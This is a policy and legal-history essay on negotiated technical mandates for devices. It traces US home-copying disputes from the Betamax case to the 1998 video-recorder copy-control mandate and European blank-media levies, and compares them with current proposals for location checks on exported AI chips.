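# Negotiated technical mandates on devices: from copy controls to AI controls

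## What a negotiated technical mandate is

A technical mandate is a legal duty to build a stated function into every device of a given kind. It is negotiated when the affected industries have largely settled its terms among themselves before the state adopts them. Many examples come from the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, when makers of tape and video recorders, record companies, film studios and members of Congress argued over circuits that would limit copying at home. One argument ended in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required a copying limit in digital music recorders. Similar bargaining has since taken place over safety functions in phones and cameras, and over location checks in the chips that run AI systems.

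### Mandates and the alternatives to them

Technical mandates are older than the dispute over copying. The All Channels Receiver Act of 1962 let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, stop manufacturers from selling television sets that could not receive UHF stations, which used a higher band of frequencies. Congress wanted to help those stations grow. *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989), a study of home taping by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, cited the act as a precedent for a similar duty on recorders. The precedent is imperfect because the function that record companies wanted would make a recorder do less, whereas a UHF tuner let television buyers receive more stations.

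That function is a copy control, which blocks or limits copying of marked material. It requires both a mark in the recording and a circuit in the recorder that detects the mark and responds to it. Rights holders, the owners of copyright in music or film, can add the mark themselves, but it has no effect in a machine that doesn't respond to it. In 1989, record companies could not use any of the audio copy-control systems then available without changes to the hardware, most of which came from overseas firms. They needed either the device makers' agreement or a law requiring the changes.

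A levy avoids the problem because it requires no change to the device. It is a charge on recorders or blank media that compensates rights holders for home copying, and Poort (2013), in *Copyright levies*, notes that many countries have one. According to *The future of levies in a digital environment* (2003), levies rest on the premise that nobody can control private copying, or charge for it, one person at a time. They are only roughly fair, since someone who tapes lectures pays the same as someone who tapes albums. A levy and a copy control can also work together. Recording engineers described to the Office of Technology Assessment a prepaid card that would override the control in a recorder and deduct a fee for each copy.

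Firms can also skip the legislature and agree on a voluntary industry standard, but such a standard has two weaknesses. It does not bind a manufacturer who stayed out of the talks, who can then sell an unrestricted recorder to customers unhappy with the restricted ones. It also exposes the participating firms to antitrust suits, because competitors who jointly withhold a feature from buyers may be restraining trade. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, American law protects competitors who lobby the government together, but it does not protect their private agreements. The Justice Department could review a planned agreement in advance, though private plaintiffs could still sue afterwards. Industries that have reached a deal therefore have a strong reason to write it up as a bill and take it to Congress together, which is why negotiated mandates exist.

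A control by private licence relies on contract and secrecy. Blu-ray discs are the standard example. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) describes how encryption and licensing agreements ensure that only licensed players can read a disc. Each device has its own keys, and the licensing authority can revoke a compromised key so that hacked players cannot play later releases. Makers who want to sell players accept the terms because they cannot get the keys any other way. The state usually supports the system with an anti-circumvention law, which bans breaking a technical control or supplying tools to break it. Such a law is not itself a mandate. The American one, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 17*, does not force makers of consumer electronics to design products that respond to any particular lock. A licence therefore binds only the makers who need the keys.

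### Who wanted what

Device makers wanted to release new recorders without being sued. A mandate requires them to add circuitry and sell a product that does less than some buyers would like. In exchange, they can ask for a liability shield, a legal promise that nobody may sue makers or users for specified conduct, such as taping an album for private use.

Rights holders had differing interests. Record companies usually own the recording, songwriters and music publishers usually own the composition, and performers depend on royalties from the record company. A strict copy control might protect sales for all of them, but one that permits some copying brings in no money for those copies, so a songwriter may prefer a levy to a copy-control chip.

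A deal between the industries offered legislators a settlement they did not have to design and spared them from deciding whether home copying was lawful. By 1989, members of Congress had introduced more than 400 bills to change copyright law since the Copyright Act of 1976, many prompted by a new machine. The Office of Technology Assessment thought such deals were a poor way to make law, because a series of private agreements, each for one device, would change the boundaries of copyright before Congress had considered where they should be. Regulators have to enforce the controls. If users can bypass a control, the government may want to outlaw the bypass, and then someone has to inspect products and monitor imports. The Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body, disputed that technical controls would need more government involvement than royalties do.

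Consumers had the most obvious loss and the least influence in the negotiations. The protection that suits them best is encoding rules, which limit when rights holders may switch on a copy control. As early as 1989, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that Congress might forbid broadcasters to transmit codes that stopped viewers from recording a programme to watch later. It also described the opposite policy, in which Congress would require radio stations to pass on any anticopying code in the records they played. The same circuit in a recorder could thus serve either policy, depending on the rules for using it.

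### Why home copying became a dispute

Cheap cassette and video recorders had made copying an ordinary household habit by the 1980s. In a survey of 1,500 people for the Office of Technology Assessment in autumn 1988, four in ten Americans aged ten and over had taped recorded music in the past year, about double the share ten years earlier. They taped individual pieces more than a billion times a year. Most people who copied a record, cassette or disc owned the original and copied it for their own use, often to play in the car or on a portable player. About a fifth had made a copy for a friend or copied something borrowed. Respondents generally thought this copying was acceptable as long as nobody sold the copies, and they strongly opposed every fee or technical limit the interviewers asked about.

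It was legally unclear whether home taping of music infringed copyright. Copyright law rested on the assumption that copying was done by large, visible businesses that copyright owners could find and sue. A House committee's report on a 1971 amendment had made clear that Congress meant to permit home taping, but nothing comparable accompanied the 1976 act. Record companies could therefore argue that taping infringed copyright, and the electronics industry could argue that it did not.

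The two sides also disagreed about the harm. Record companies said that taping displaced sales and hurt new artists most. Electronics firms replied that it advertised music, and about one person in seven in the 1988 survey had bought a recording intending to tape it. The economist Fred Mannering used the survey to estimate the effects of a complete ban on home taping. The estimated change in record-company revenue varied by a factor of 30 across 24 combinations of assumptions, but consumers and society as a whole were worse off in all of them. That result applies only to the short term. Over a longer period, higher revenue might lead to more music, and the net effect could be positive or negative. A control that still let people copy their own records would have smaller effects on everyone than a complete ban.

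Digital recording intensified the dispute over home copying. An analog cassette recorder stores sound as a continuously varying magnetic pattern. Each copy picks up noise and loses detail, and a copy of that copy is worse again. Archivists call this decline generation loss. *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)*, from the writers' organisation Authors Alliance, argues that record companies largely tolerated homemade tapes because of it. A digital recording is a list of numbers. On a compact disc, they are measurements of the sound wave taken 44,100 times a second. A machine that copies the numbers correctly produces a recording identical to the original, and that copy can be copied again without loss. In 1986, Japanese and European manufacturers announced that they would sell digital audiotape recorders to American consumers, and the record companies saw every buyer as a potential mass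 producer of perfect copies.

The evidence of the time makes it hard to judge how real that danger was. People in the 1988 survey made few copies from homemade tapes. Perhaps generation loss deterred them, in which case digital machines would change their behaviour, or perhaps they had no interest in long chains of copies. Digital recording removed generation loss, but it also made copying easier to control, because digital formats have spare channels alongside the music that can hold a copyright mark for a chip to read.

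### The comparison with AI

Policy writers have returned to these disputes because governments are again asking hardware firms to build in a control that the firms' customers did not request. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Location verification, meaning technical or physical checks that an exported AI chip is where its owner says it is, has become a key proposal for enforcement, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act would require such checks, and in November 2026 it was under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip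 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). People on several sides argue from precedent. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the chip maker Nvidia invokes the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, as a warning against any such control. *On-Device Watermarking* argues the opposite for cameras and microphones, saying that rules on hardware makers have clear blueprints to follow. Authors Alliance draws on the 1992 recording act to judge proposals for a levy on AI companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to controls in AI hardware is getting chip makers to adopt them, and that technical feasibility is a lesser problem. If that is right, the old bargains are directly relevant, because they were attempts to get makers to agree.

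### Seven questions, and three kinds of success

A precedent is useful only if we know why it turned out as it did, so we ask seven questions about each of these fights. The first is who asked for the control and who paid for it. The party that pays initially may not bear the cost in the end. The Office of Technology Assessment expected copy controls to raise the price of recorders, and makers to pass a levy on to their customers. A maker can accept a cost that falls equally on every competitor and is passed on to buyers, but a cost that sends buyers to a rival product is much harder to accept.

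What would have happened without a deal also matters. A firm that expects to win in court, or that already has its product in millions of homes, has little reason to sign. If the threat of a lawsuit is keeping its product off the shelves, the firm may see a copy control as a small concession, and its agreement then reflects the legal threat more than the merits of the control.

It matters whether the technology was tested independently, because claims that a control works come mostly from those who want it, and claims that it cannot work come mostly from those who would have to install it. The early evidence on home taping had the same problem. Interested firms and trade groups paid for the surveys and did not publish their full methods and data, so Congress's researchers commissioned their own survey.

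How a mandate defines the device can determine whether it succeeds. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that words such as "tape" and "blank" would open loopholes. For example, a seller could escape a levy on blank tape by selling tape with something already on it for the customer to record over. The office also foresaw that one medium would soon hold either music or computer data. A narrow definition leaves users free to do the same copying on an unregulated machine, while a wide one covers general-purpose devices such as computers, which have many other uses, and leads their makers to oppose the mandate.

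Mandates also differ in what makers get in return and in whether the state has the legal power to impose the duty. Makers may get a liability shield, encoding rules that keep the product attractive, or only an end to the dispute. In 1962 Congress gave the FCC explicit authority over television tuners. If a regulator lacks such a grant, a court may strike down its rule, even if many firms supported it.

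The last question is who was absent from the talks. Record companies and recorder manufacturers could reach a deal without songwriters, performers, consumers or computer firms. Those left out may be unable to veto the text, but they can lobby against it, sue, or build or buy products it does not cover.

Even with good answers to all seven questions, people can disagree about whether a mandate worked, because success can mean that the law passed, that makers sold devices that comply with it, or that the mandate achieved its purpose. The television rule of 1962, for example, can be judged by whether the act passed, whether shops sold sets with UHF tuners, or whether UHF stations gained enough viewers to survive. Someone who cites a mandate as proof that device controls are practical usually has the compliant devices in mind, while a critic who calls the same mandate a failure is usually thinking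 of its purpose, so both may be right.

The parties to a negotiated mandate may dispute its purpose, since each has its own. Rights holders want fewer unpaid copies or more money for copies, while device makers want permission to sell their devices. A control that hardly reduces copying can therefore still be worthwhile for the maker who agreed to install it, provided the maker remains protected from liability.

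## Video recorders: a levy defeated and a copy control accepted, 1976 to 1998

The makers of video recorders won protection from liability in court, without agreeing to a levy or a copy control in exchange. Fourteen years later they accepted a copy control under a law that left most of that protection intact.

### The suit over the Betamax

Sony put its Betamax recorder on the market in November 1975, according to *Copyright Law* (Wallace, 1984), a briefing for Congress. The machine had its own tuner and a timer, so its owner could record one channel while watching another, or record a programme while out of the house. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued in 1976. According to *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that ended the case, they sought damages and profits from Sony but nothing from the viewers who taped. They also sought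 an injunction that would either stop sales or, in effect, impose a copy control by forcing Sony to make the machine incapable of recording copyrighted broadcasts.

The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979, holding that home recording of free broadcasts was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Even if it were not, he held, Sony was not liable, because it had only sold a product with many uses, like a typewriter or a camera. Each side had surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and both surveys found that most people used the machine mainly for time-shifting, that is, recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4 per cent of owners did this at least half the time. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far but predicted smaller audiences for reruns and cinema releases, which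 the judge thought speculative. They also complained that a copyright owner "has lost control over his program", which a copy control would have addressed but a levy would not.

In October 1981 a federal appeals court reversed him. It left his findings of fact in place but held that home taping could not be fair use, because it was not a "productive" use such as research or criticism. It also held Sony liable, since virtually all television was under copyright and the recorder's main purpose was to copy it. The court distinguished video recorders from audio recorders and photocopiers, which it thought hardly raised a copyright problem. As a remedy, it suggested that Sony might keep selling the machine and pay a continuing royalty. If this ruling had stood, every other maker of video recorders would have faced the same claim.

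### A free shield or a paid one

The decision turned the owners of an estimated 3 million video recorders into infringers. Within two days, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Stanford Parris proposed a simple exemption for private taping. In December, Senator Charles Mathias offered an amendment that kept the exemption but required makers to pay a royalty on every recorder and blank tape, at a rate set by a federal agency, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal. Representative Don Edwards introduced a similar bill in February 1982, and in March both men extended their proposals to audio.

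CBS, which owned a television network and a large record company, lobbied the White House for the paid version that summer. According to its papers in the Reagan Library's White House folder *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (5)*, the royalties would go into a pool, which copyright owners would divide by agreement or, failing that, leave to the Tribunal. The bill would also require the copyright owner's permission for commercial record rental, because shops had begun renting albums to people who taped them at home. By June 1982 the two versions had 24 sponsors in the Senate and 76 in the House. Makers had reason to dislike the House bill, which, according to another memorandum in the Reagan Library, would free home tapers from liability and make manufacturers and importers directly liable for infringement.

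Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade body, told a House subcommittee that a bare exemption would take his members' property without payment, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. The record companies offered more figures. According to CBS, record shipments fell from 727 million units in 1978 to 593 million in 1981, while blank cassette shipments nearly doubled in ten years. Home tapers copied the equivalent of 455 million albums a year, nearly as many as the industry sold. The economist Alan Greenspan estimated in Senate testimony that home tapers would otherwise have bought roughly 40 per cent of what they taped. CBS put the annual loss at between $800 million and $1 billion.

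Much of this rested on surveys by CBS and by Warner, another owner of record labels. In a footnote to its memorandum, CBS conceded that piracy, counterfeiting and a sluggish economy were also hurting the industry, so taping may not explain the whole fall in shipments. Still, the case for a levy was stronger in music than in television, because someone who tapes a borrowed album may well be avoiding a purchase, while advertisers have already paid for the show that a viewer time-shifts.

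The record companies also had to show that there was a legal wrong to compensate. They and the music publishers commissioned a memorandum from Melville Nimmer, who wrote a leading treatise on copyright. He argued that the Senate had never agreed to the 1971 House report, which had seemed to permit home audio taping, and that the report had not changed the songwriters' older copyright. Days before the hearings, his law firm decided that he could not testify, citing a possible conflict with other clients. The two trade bodies submitted the memorandum anyway.

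The makers answered through the Home Recording Rights Coalition, which Sound & Vision's *Congressional Subcommittee Declares War on VCRs and PCs* describes as a group of consumers, retailers, electronics servicers and others, dating from 1981. This breadth helped when CBS was telling officials that taping replaced an American product with a Japanese one. The coalition's lawyer, Charles Ferris, told the House subcommittee that copyright was mainly meant to give the public access to works and that the trial had found no harm. Nina Cornell, an economist, warned that collecting and distributing the royalties would need a costly new programme inside an agency that had trouble running its existing ones. Eugene Kummel, chairman of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson Worldwide, said that advertisers would keep paying for audiences that included tapers. If he was right, the studios were seeking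 compensation for a loss they would not suffer.

Wallace records that lobbyists on both sides expected Congress to pass something in 1982, but it passed neither version. Mathias and Edwards tried again in 1983 with a levy bill that left the rate to private negotiation, with binding arbitration if the parties could not agree. Edwards said copyright owners should not have to prove economic harm. By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear Sony's appeal, which gave anyone undecided a reason to wait.

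### The ruling of 1984

The Court ruled for Sony on 17 January 1984, by five votes to four, after hearing argument twice. Copyright law had no express rule on when a seller is responsible for what buyers do with a product, so Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed one from patent law. A patent owner cannot block the sale of a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses, merely because some buyers use it to infringe, since that would give the owner control over a product the patent does not cover. By the same reasoning, someone who sells copying equipment is not liable for buyers' infringements if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Because the equipment only has to be capable of such uses, a studio cannot win merely by showing that many buyers infringe.

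The Betamax passed this test on two grounds. First, many copyright owners did not mind home taping. Representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues had testified that they did not object, and an educational channel in Los Angeles authorised some taping for 62 of the 107 programmes in its guide. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than 3 million families a day, called home recording a real service to them. Universal and Disney together accounted for well under 10 per cent of programming, and the majority would not let them decide for everyone else. Second, time-shifting was fair use even where the owner objected. Because the copying was private and noncommercial, the studios had to show that harm was likely, and they had not. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought the studios' claim much less novel than the majority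 suggested.

Before this ruling, a levy bill offered the makers some certainty about a business that the appeals court had put at risk. The ruling gave them that certainty without a levy, and its test would also protect later machines that had substantial lawful uses. Stevens added that Congress might take "a fresh look at this new technology", so the studios could still ask for a levy, but it would now charge makers and their customers for a practice that the Supreme Court had just found lawful.

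Litman (1989), in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*, offers a wider explanation of why such bills fail. For most of the twentieth century, Congress relied on the affected industries to negotiate copyright law among themselves, and bills stalled when those negotiations stalled. An industry content with the existing law can therefore block a new one by not agreeing to anything.

The record companies kept trying, since the ruling had concerned television. The Congressional Record's *Sound Recording and Reproducing*, an index to the debates of 1986, lists a Home Audio Recording Act that would have put a royalty on audio recording devices. The Senate held hearings on it, but it did not become law. The makers of audio recorders also had little to fear from the courts, because the devices had many lawful uses and even the appeals court that ruled against Sony had regarded them as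 ordinary articles of commerce. West Germany already had a royalty system for home taping, but Congress enacted none in these years. Patry (1994), in *Copyright Law and Practice*, finds that one part of the package did pass, a 1984 ban on renting out records without permission, which burdened rental shops but imposed nothing on the makers of recorders.

### From payment to blocking

The studios then changed their request. The Sony case had concerned home recording of free broadcasts, not pay television or the copying of films bought or rented on cassette. In September 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986), Valenti asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to require a device in every video recorder that would stop people from connecting two machines to copy a film. The device would read a marker on the cassette, leave normal playback alone, and interrupt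 the picture every 30 seconds if anyone tried to copy it. He said it would cost less than 15 cents a machine and would not affect the taping of television.

A manufacturers' group replied that the studios could not show any loss. It argued that few people would spend $6 to $8 on a rental and a blank tape to keep a copy of a film they could rent for a dollar. The group added that video recorders would bring the film industry $1.8 billion in cassette business that year, although studios had gone to court to stop the sale of recorders. James Fifield, the head of the video company CBS/Fox, said that manufacturers were unlikely to install the device voluntarily because buyers would prefer unrestricted machines.

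Such a law had seemed unlikely not long before. Nimmer's memorandum quotes Barbara Ringer, then Assistant Register of Copyrights, telling a House subcommittee in 1971 that she did not see anybody "forcing legislation that would engineer a piece of equipment" to prevent home taping. Congress did not pass such a law in 1986 either.

### How automatic gain control works

The film industry came to rely on a method that needed no new device because it used a circuit video recorders already had. The method is best known as Macrovision, after the company that sold it. The circuit, called an automatic gain control, keeps a recording at a steady strength by turning a strong incoming signal down and a weak one up. To judge the strength, the recorder measures part of the signal in the short gap between pictures, which never appears on the screen. A protected cassette carries extra, abnormally strong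 pulses in that gap. A television set generally ignores them, so the film plays normally. In a recorder, they cause the gain control to turn the whole signal down, so the copy is dim and unstable.

The method let people record protected films but made the copies unpleasant to watch. It depended on the recorder's design, because a machine whose gain circuit did not react to the pulses would make clean copies, whether or not its manufacturer intended that.

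### The mandate of 1998

Section 1201(k) of the US Copyright Act removed that freedom of design. It became law on 28 October 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which also contains the general anti-circumvention law. From that day, no manufacturer could redesign a VHS or 8mm model that responded to the gain control method so that it no longer did. The main duty took effect 18 months later, in April 2000. It barred anyone from making, importing or selling a new VHS recorder, 8mm camcorder, or any other analog video cassette recorder that accepted the American television signal, unless the device conformed to that method. The duty would apply to Beta recorders only once annual sales reached 1,000, and to 8mm recorders without a camera only once annual sales reached 20,000.

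A recorder conforms if it detects the signal and refuses to record, or if it makes a copy that is "meaningfully distorted or degraded" on playback. The law thus states a result and lets each maker decide how to reach it. It relies on what the electronics and film industries commonly understood the terms to mean on the day of enactment, rather than describing the technology itself. The section also protects a second method, colorstripe, which puts distracting lines through the picture of a copy. Professional recorders and legally made second-hand machines are exempt.

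The encoding rules in the same section limit when studios may use the controls. Studios may use them on prerecorded cassettes and on pay-per-view, where a viewer chooses a programme and pays a separate fee. On subscription channels, they may stop viewers from copying a recording but not from making the first recording. They may not use the controls on free broadcasts. A maker who sells a recorder that does not conform is treated like a seller of circumvention tools, and a studio that uses the controls where the rules forbid them commits an "act of circumvention" for the purpose of damages.

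### Why the makers accepted it

The statements in Congress came from the bill's supporters, and the makers' motives must be inferred mostly from the terms they obtained. Senator Ernest Hollings said at a later U.S. Senate hearing that industry agreed on Macrovision first and Congress then required it. Many recorders already responded to the signal, as the ban on redesigning them implies, so their makers could comply by leaving the circuit as it was. A law also solved the problem Fifield had described in 1986. Macrovision had the most to gain. In a press release reproduced in DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard*, the company welcomed the act as recognition of its technology as the industry standard.

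The age of the product mattered as well. In 1976 the studios had challenged a new machine whose market was still forming. By 1998 the analog video recorder was a mature product, and one of its formats sold so poorly that Congress set a threshold of 1,000 sales a year. The duty did not extend to whatever would replace the analog recorder. In the Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy both stressed that the provision covered only analog recorders and set no precedent for computers or software.

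The 1998 encoding rules protected time-shifting, the feature that sold video recorders, by keeping the copy control off free broadcasts. In the 1978 surveys, most owners had used their recorders chiefly to time-shift television, and the injunction the studios sought could have ended that use. Senator John Ashcroft told the Senate that Congress had limited the provision so that it would not impair the home taping that the Betamax ruling had recognised. Makers gave up the copying of rented films and pay-per-view, which that ruling had never protected.

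The Home Recording Rights Coalition had campaigned against early versions of the bill, along with librarians, educators and computer manufacturers, because they feared restraints on video recorders and personal computers. Ashcroft had worried that a court might read the general ban on circumvention as a design mandate for every product, and he wrote the clause that rules this out. The final act kept the clause but made an exception for video recorders, which he called a "single, very limited, and carefully defined mandate". According to the Congressional Record, Representative Tom Bliley told the House that makers of popular electronics would face no design mandate for new products. An obligation on an old machine was a modest concession for that assurance, which probably mattered more to the makers than anything in the section on video recorders.

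The conference committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills added the video recorder provision, which Leahy noted had been in neither chamber's original bill. Members of Congress therefore had little occasion to ask how much copying it would prevent. The same act created a new protection for boat hull designs, which Hatch regarded as an experiment. At his suggestion, that protection was to expire after two years, and federal officials had to study its effects twice. The video recorder mandate has no expiry date, and the act does not require anyone to study how much copying it prevents.

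## Levies on recorders and blank tape: paying for copying instead of blocking it

Congress did not give American rights holders a levy on home taping in the 1980s, but several European governments had already chosen to require payment for copying instead of blocking it. Their laws let people copy music and films at home for private use, and rights holders receive money instead of the power to forbid it.

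### The German levy

West Germany's copyright law of 1965 put a charge on recording equipment. An amendment that took effect in July 1985 added a charge on blank tape, so that people who recorded more also paid more. The Office of Technology Assessment reported rates of DM 2.50 for an audio recorder, DM 18 for a video recorder, and 12 pfennigs for each hour of blank audio tape. A 90-minute cassette therefore carried a charge of about ten American cents.

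Makers and importers paid the money to collecting societies, which gather royalties for their members. Because nobody knew what was on the tapes, the societies divided the money by fixed shares. For audio, 42 per cent went to composers and music publishers through a society called GEMA, and 16 per cent went to authors of lyrics and other texts. The other 42 per cent went to performers and record producers, with performers taking nearly two-thirds of it. Film authors and producers received half of the video money. In 1987 the levy raised DM 93.5 million, about $50 million. More than two-thirds of it came from video, where American makers had just won the right to pay nothing.

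GEMA's president, Erich Schulze, told the Office of Technology Assessment that sales of blank tape had risen and prices had fallen since the charge began. GEMA had an interest in that conclusion, and prices may have fallen for other reasons. Still, a charge of a few cents did not destroy the market for tape.

### Britain accepts a levy and drops it

Home taping of copyrighted music was an infringement in Britain. In the mid-1980s the government said in a white paper that a levy on blank tape was the best solution and promised to enact one. About two years later it dropped the plan. Kenneth Clarke, the trade and industry minister, called a levy "wrong and indefensible". He argued that it would fall unfairly on consumers, especially people with impaired sight, that most of the money would go to people who were already well off, and that collecting it would require a new bureaucracy.

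The music industry's own figures weakened its case. One estimate put its losses from home taping at the equivalent of $1.3 billion a year, more than the $1.04 billion of recordings it shipped, and those shipments had just grown by 23 per cent. A levy would have raised only about $12 million a year by one estimate, less than 1 per cent of the claimed loss.

The industry also cited a poll in which 60 per cent of consumers called a ten-pence charge on blank tape the best solution. Another 15 per cent preferred a signal that would spoil copies, 2 per cent preferred prosecution, and the rest had no opinion. Since these answers account for everyone, the pollsters apparently did not offer the option of no change. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked Americans about both options, 63 per cent rated no change fair and 59 per cent rated a fee on blank tape unfair.

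In May 1988 a parliamentary committee voted by 12 to 10 to let the government introduce a levy, but the House of Commons rejected the idea that summer by 134 to 37. The industry then took its campaign to the European Community, which left the decision to each government. The 1988 copyright act kept home taping unlawful and gave rights holders no payment for it.

### How far levies had spread

By 1989, eleven countries had enacted a levy or a tax on private copying, although Australia, Portugal and Spain had not yet set their rates. Two years later, the head of the US Copyright Office counted 17 such countries. In 1992, Congress adopted a royalty on digital recorders.

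The schemes differed most in where the money went. France required its collecting societies to spend a quarter of the money on new productions and live performances. Austria reserved just over half for social and cultural purposes. Sweden's scheme was a tax, and the state kept 127 million of the 130 million kronor it collected between June 1987 and June 1988. An official count of countries with such schemes is therefore a poor guide to how well musicians were compensated.

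Levies also put pressure on countries that had none. Australia planned to share its levy money only with countries that ran a similar system, which excluded the United States and Britain, the main suppliers of its foreign music. American supporters of a levy emphasized this exclusion and argued that American musicians could expect payment abroad only if Congress enacted a reciprocal scheme.

### How much harm home taping did

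A levy compensates for a loss, so its supporters have to show that the loss occurred and roughly how large it was. The survey that the Office of Technology Assessment commissioned in 1988 was the most careful attempt. Interviewers completed 1,501 telephone interviews with a national sample, averaging 25 minutes each. They included extra people aged 15 to 29, because younger people are less likely to take part in surveys, and weighted the results to match the population. They introduced the survey as a study of audio and video technology so that people would not prepare answers about copying. Most questions concerned the last time someone had bought, played or taped music, because people remember one recent event better than a general habit. Both industries reviewed the design, and the office published the questionnaire and the data.

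The estimate of lost sales rests on three answers from people who had taped a record, cassette or compact disc in the past year:

- 57 per cent could have bought the same material.
- Of those, 49 per cent said they would have bought it if they had been unable to tape.
- Of those, 77 per cent said the purchase would have been in addition to their other purchases, not in place of one.

Multiplying the three shares gives about 22 per cent, so roughly one taping in five may have displaced a sale. The office treated this as an upper limit, because typically no more than half of the people who say they would buy something do so. Halving the figure would give about one in nine. Alan Greenspan, working for the record companies, had estimated about 40 per cent.

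Other answers showed why the loss was hard to isolate. People who had bought recorded music in the past year made 88 per cent of the tapings from recordings, so the copiers were largely the industry's own customers. About a quarter of recent buyers had already heard the performer or the recording on a homemade tape. This makes it hard to count every tape as a loss, although it does not prove that taping caused the sales.

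A missed sale costs rights holders less than its full price, because the record company saves the cost of making and distributing the record. Greenspan estimated retail losses of $1.5 billion for 1984 and counted 40 per cent of that, about $600 million, as money owed to record companies, artists and songwriters. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this share was high, since royalties to performers and copyright owners normally came to about 20 per cent of the wholesale price.

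The office also commissioned three economic studies. Michael Katz showed that the effect of copying on society depends on assumptions about demand and the supply of new music, some of which are so hard to measure that more data would probably not settle them. William Johnson found that people who put a high value on their time copied less and bought more, but he could not establish statistically how far copies replaced purchases. Fred Mannering analysed 517 people who had last listened to a recording acquired in the past year. He estimated how price, income, equipment and existing collections affected their choice between a record, a cassette, a compact disc and a homemade tape. He then removed the homemade tape from the choices and calculated how much money people would need to be as satisfied as before. He thus found, as described earlier, that a ban would cost consumers more than it would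 bring the record companies.

The record companies objected that his method treated consumers as entitled to compensation for losing something they had no right to take. The Home Recording Rights Coalition agreed with the method but said he had understated the damage from a ban by counting the record companies' extra revenue as a gain, when only their profits and royalties should count. The dispute was partly legal, since the value of a homemade tape to its owner matters much less if making it was unlawful.

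Mannering modelled a ban, which is closer to a strict copy control than to a levy. People who pay a levy keep their tapes and lose only the charge. His results therefore support levies over blocking, but they are of little use for setting the rate because his estimates of lost record revenue varied widely.

### The makers' objections

The most obvious complaint about levies is that people who copy nothing pay too. In the 1988 survey, nearly three-quarters of taping occasions involved something other than recorded music, such as family voices, dictation or answering-machine messages. People who taped music were often copying records they had already bought. Supporters reply that the charge is small and that the alternatives, such as policing homes or restricting machines, are worse. Exemptions help only groups that are easy to identify, such as the schools and institutes for the blind that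 Australia planned to exempt.

Makers also call the rates arbitrary, and the early schemes support that complaint. Hungary charged 8 per cent of the price of a blank tape, so the levy was higher on an expensive tape than on a cheap one that held the same amount of music. West Germany charged by playing time. Neither measure depends on how much music people copied. Germany now relies on negotiation. According to the *Transparenzbericht 2025* of ZPÜ, the body that now collects the German levy, societies and trade associations are expected by law to agree on rates. German courts then treat an agreed rate as evidence of a fair one, even for firms that never signed, and no maker or importer has yet proved an agreed rate unfair. Bargaining gives the rates some legitimacy, but firms outside the trade associations end up with terms that their competitors accepted.

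Another objection to levies concerns grey imports, which are goods that traders bring in outside the maker's official channels. A shop that buys tape in a country without a levy can undercut one that pays it. German law therefore makes importers and dealers liable as well as manufacturers, and requires them to report what they bring in. In its *Opus* ruling of 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country that allows private copying must ensure that rights holders receive compensation even when the seller is based in another member state. Enforcement still costs money, and evasion becomes more profitable as the levy rises.

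### Phones, business buyers and streaming

The German levy outlasted the tape recorder by moving to new devices. ZPÜ is a joint body of nine collecting societies, which GEMA manages. Its income from the levy was €199.1 million in 2025, up from €182.1 million in 2024, although about €10 million of that was late payment for earlier years. Its main sources were:

| Product | Income in 2025 (€ million) |
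|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 77.0 |
| Computers and disc burners | 57.4 |
| Tablets | 42.2 |
| Hard drives | 8.4 |
| USB sticks, memory cards and blank media | 7.4 |
| Smartwatches | 4.4 |
| Home entertainment equipment | 2.2 |

Phones, computers and tablets, all general-purpose devices, supplied almost nine-tenths of the money. Running costs were 4.1 per cent, well below what Clarke's warning about bureaucracy might suggest, though the member societies have further costs when they pay their own members. The total is uncertain because more than half of it was an estimate for devices that makers had not yet reported.

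A 2001 EU directive lets member states permit private copying if rights holders receive fair compensation. Wolters Kluwer's *Exemptions and compensation schemes for commercial users* explains how the Court of Justice has applied this to device makers. Only private copying justifies the charge, but collecting it from millions of individuals is impractical, so a country may charge makers, importers and sellers, who can pass the charge on to buyers. The court presumes that anyone who owns a device capable of copying will use it to copy, but buyers who use devices for other purposes must be able to obtain an exemption or a refund without excessive difficulty.

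In January 2026 the court applied these rules to bluechip, a German computer company that had refused to pay the levy on computers it sold to businesses between 2014 and 2017. It held that Germany may charge the levy on such sales, which make up a large part of the levy's base, unless the seller shows that private copying is unlikely. Private copying is possible because an employee may copy music onto an office computer, a firm may sell its old computers to private buyers, and a self-employed person may use one computer for both work and private purposes. A written declaration from the business buyer can support an exemption if it can be verified.

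Cloud storage has not become a comparable source of income. In *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022), the court held that private copies stored on a provider's servers fall under the same rules, but that countries need not charge the provider if rights holders receive fair compensation another way, such as through the levy on the customer's phone or computer. ZPÜ's income for 2025 includes no separate item for cloud storage.

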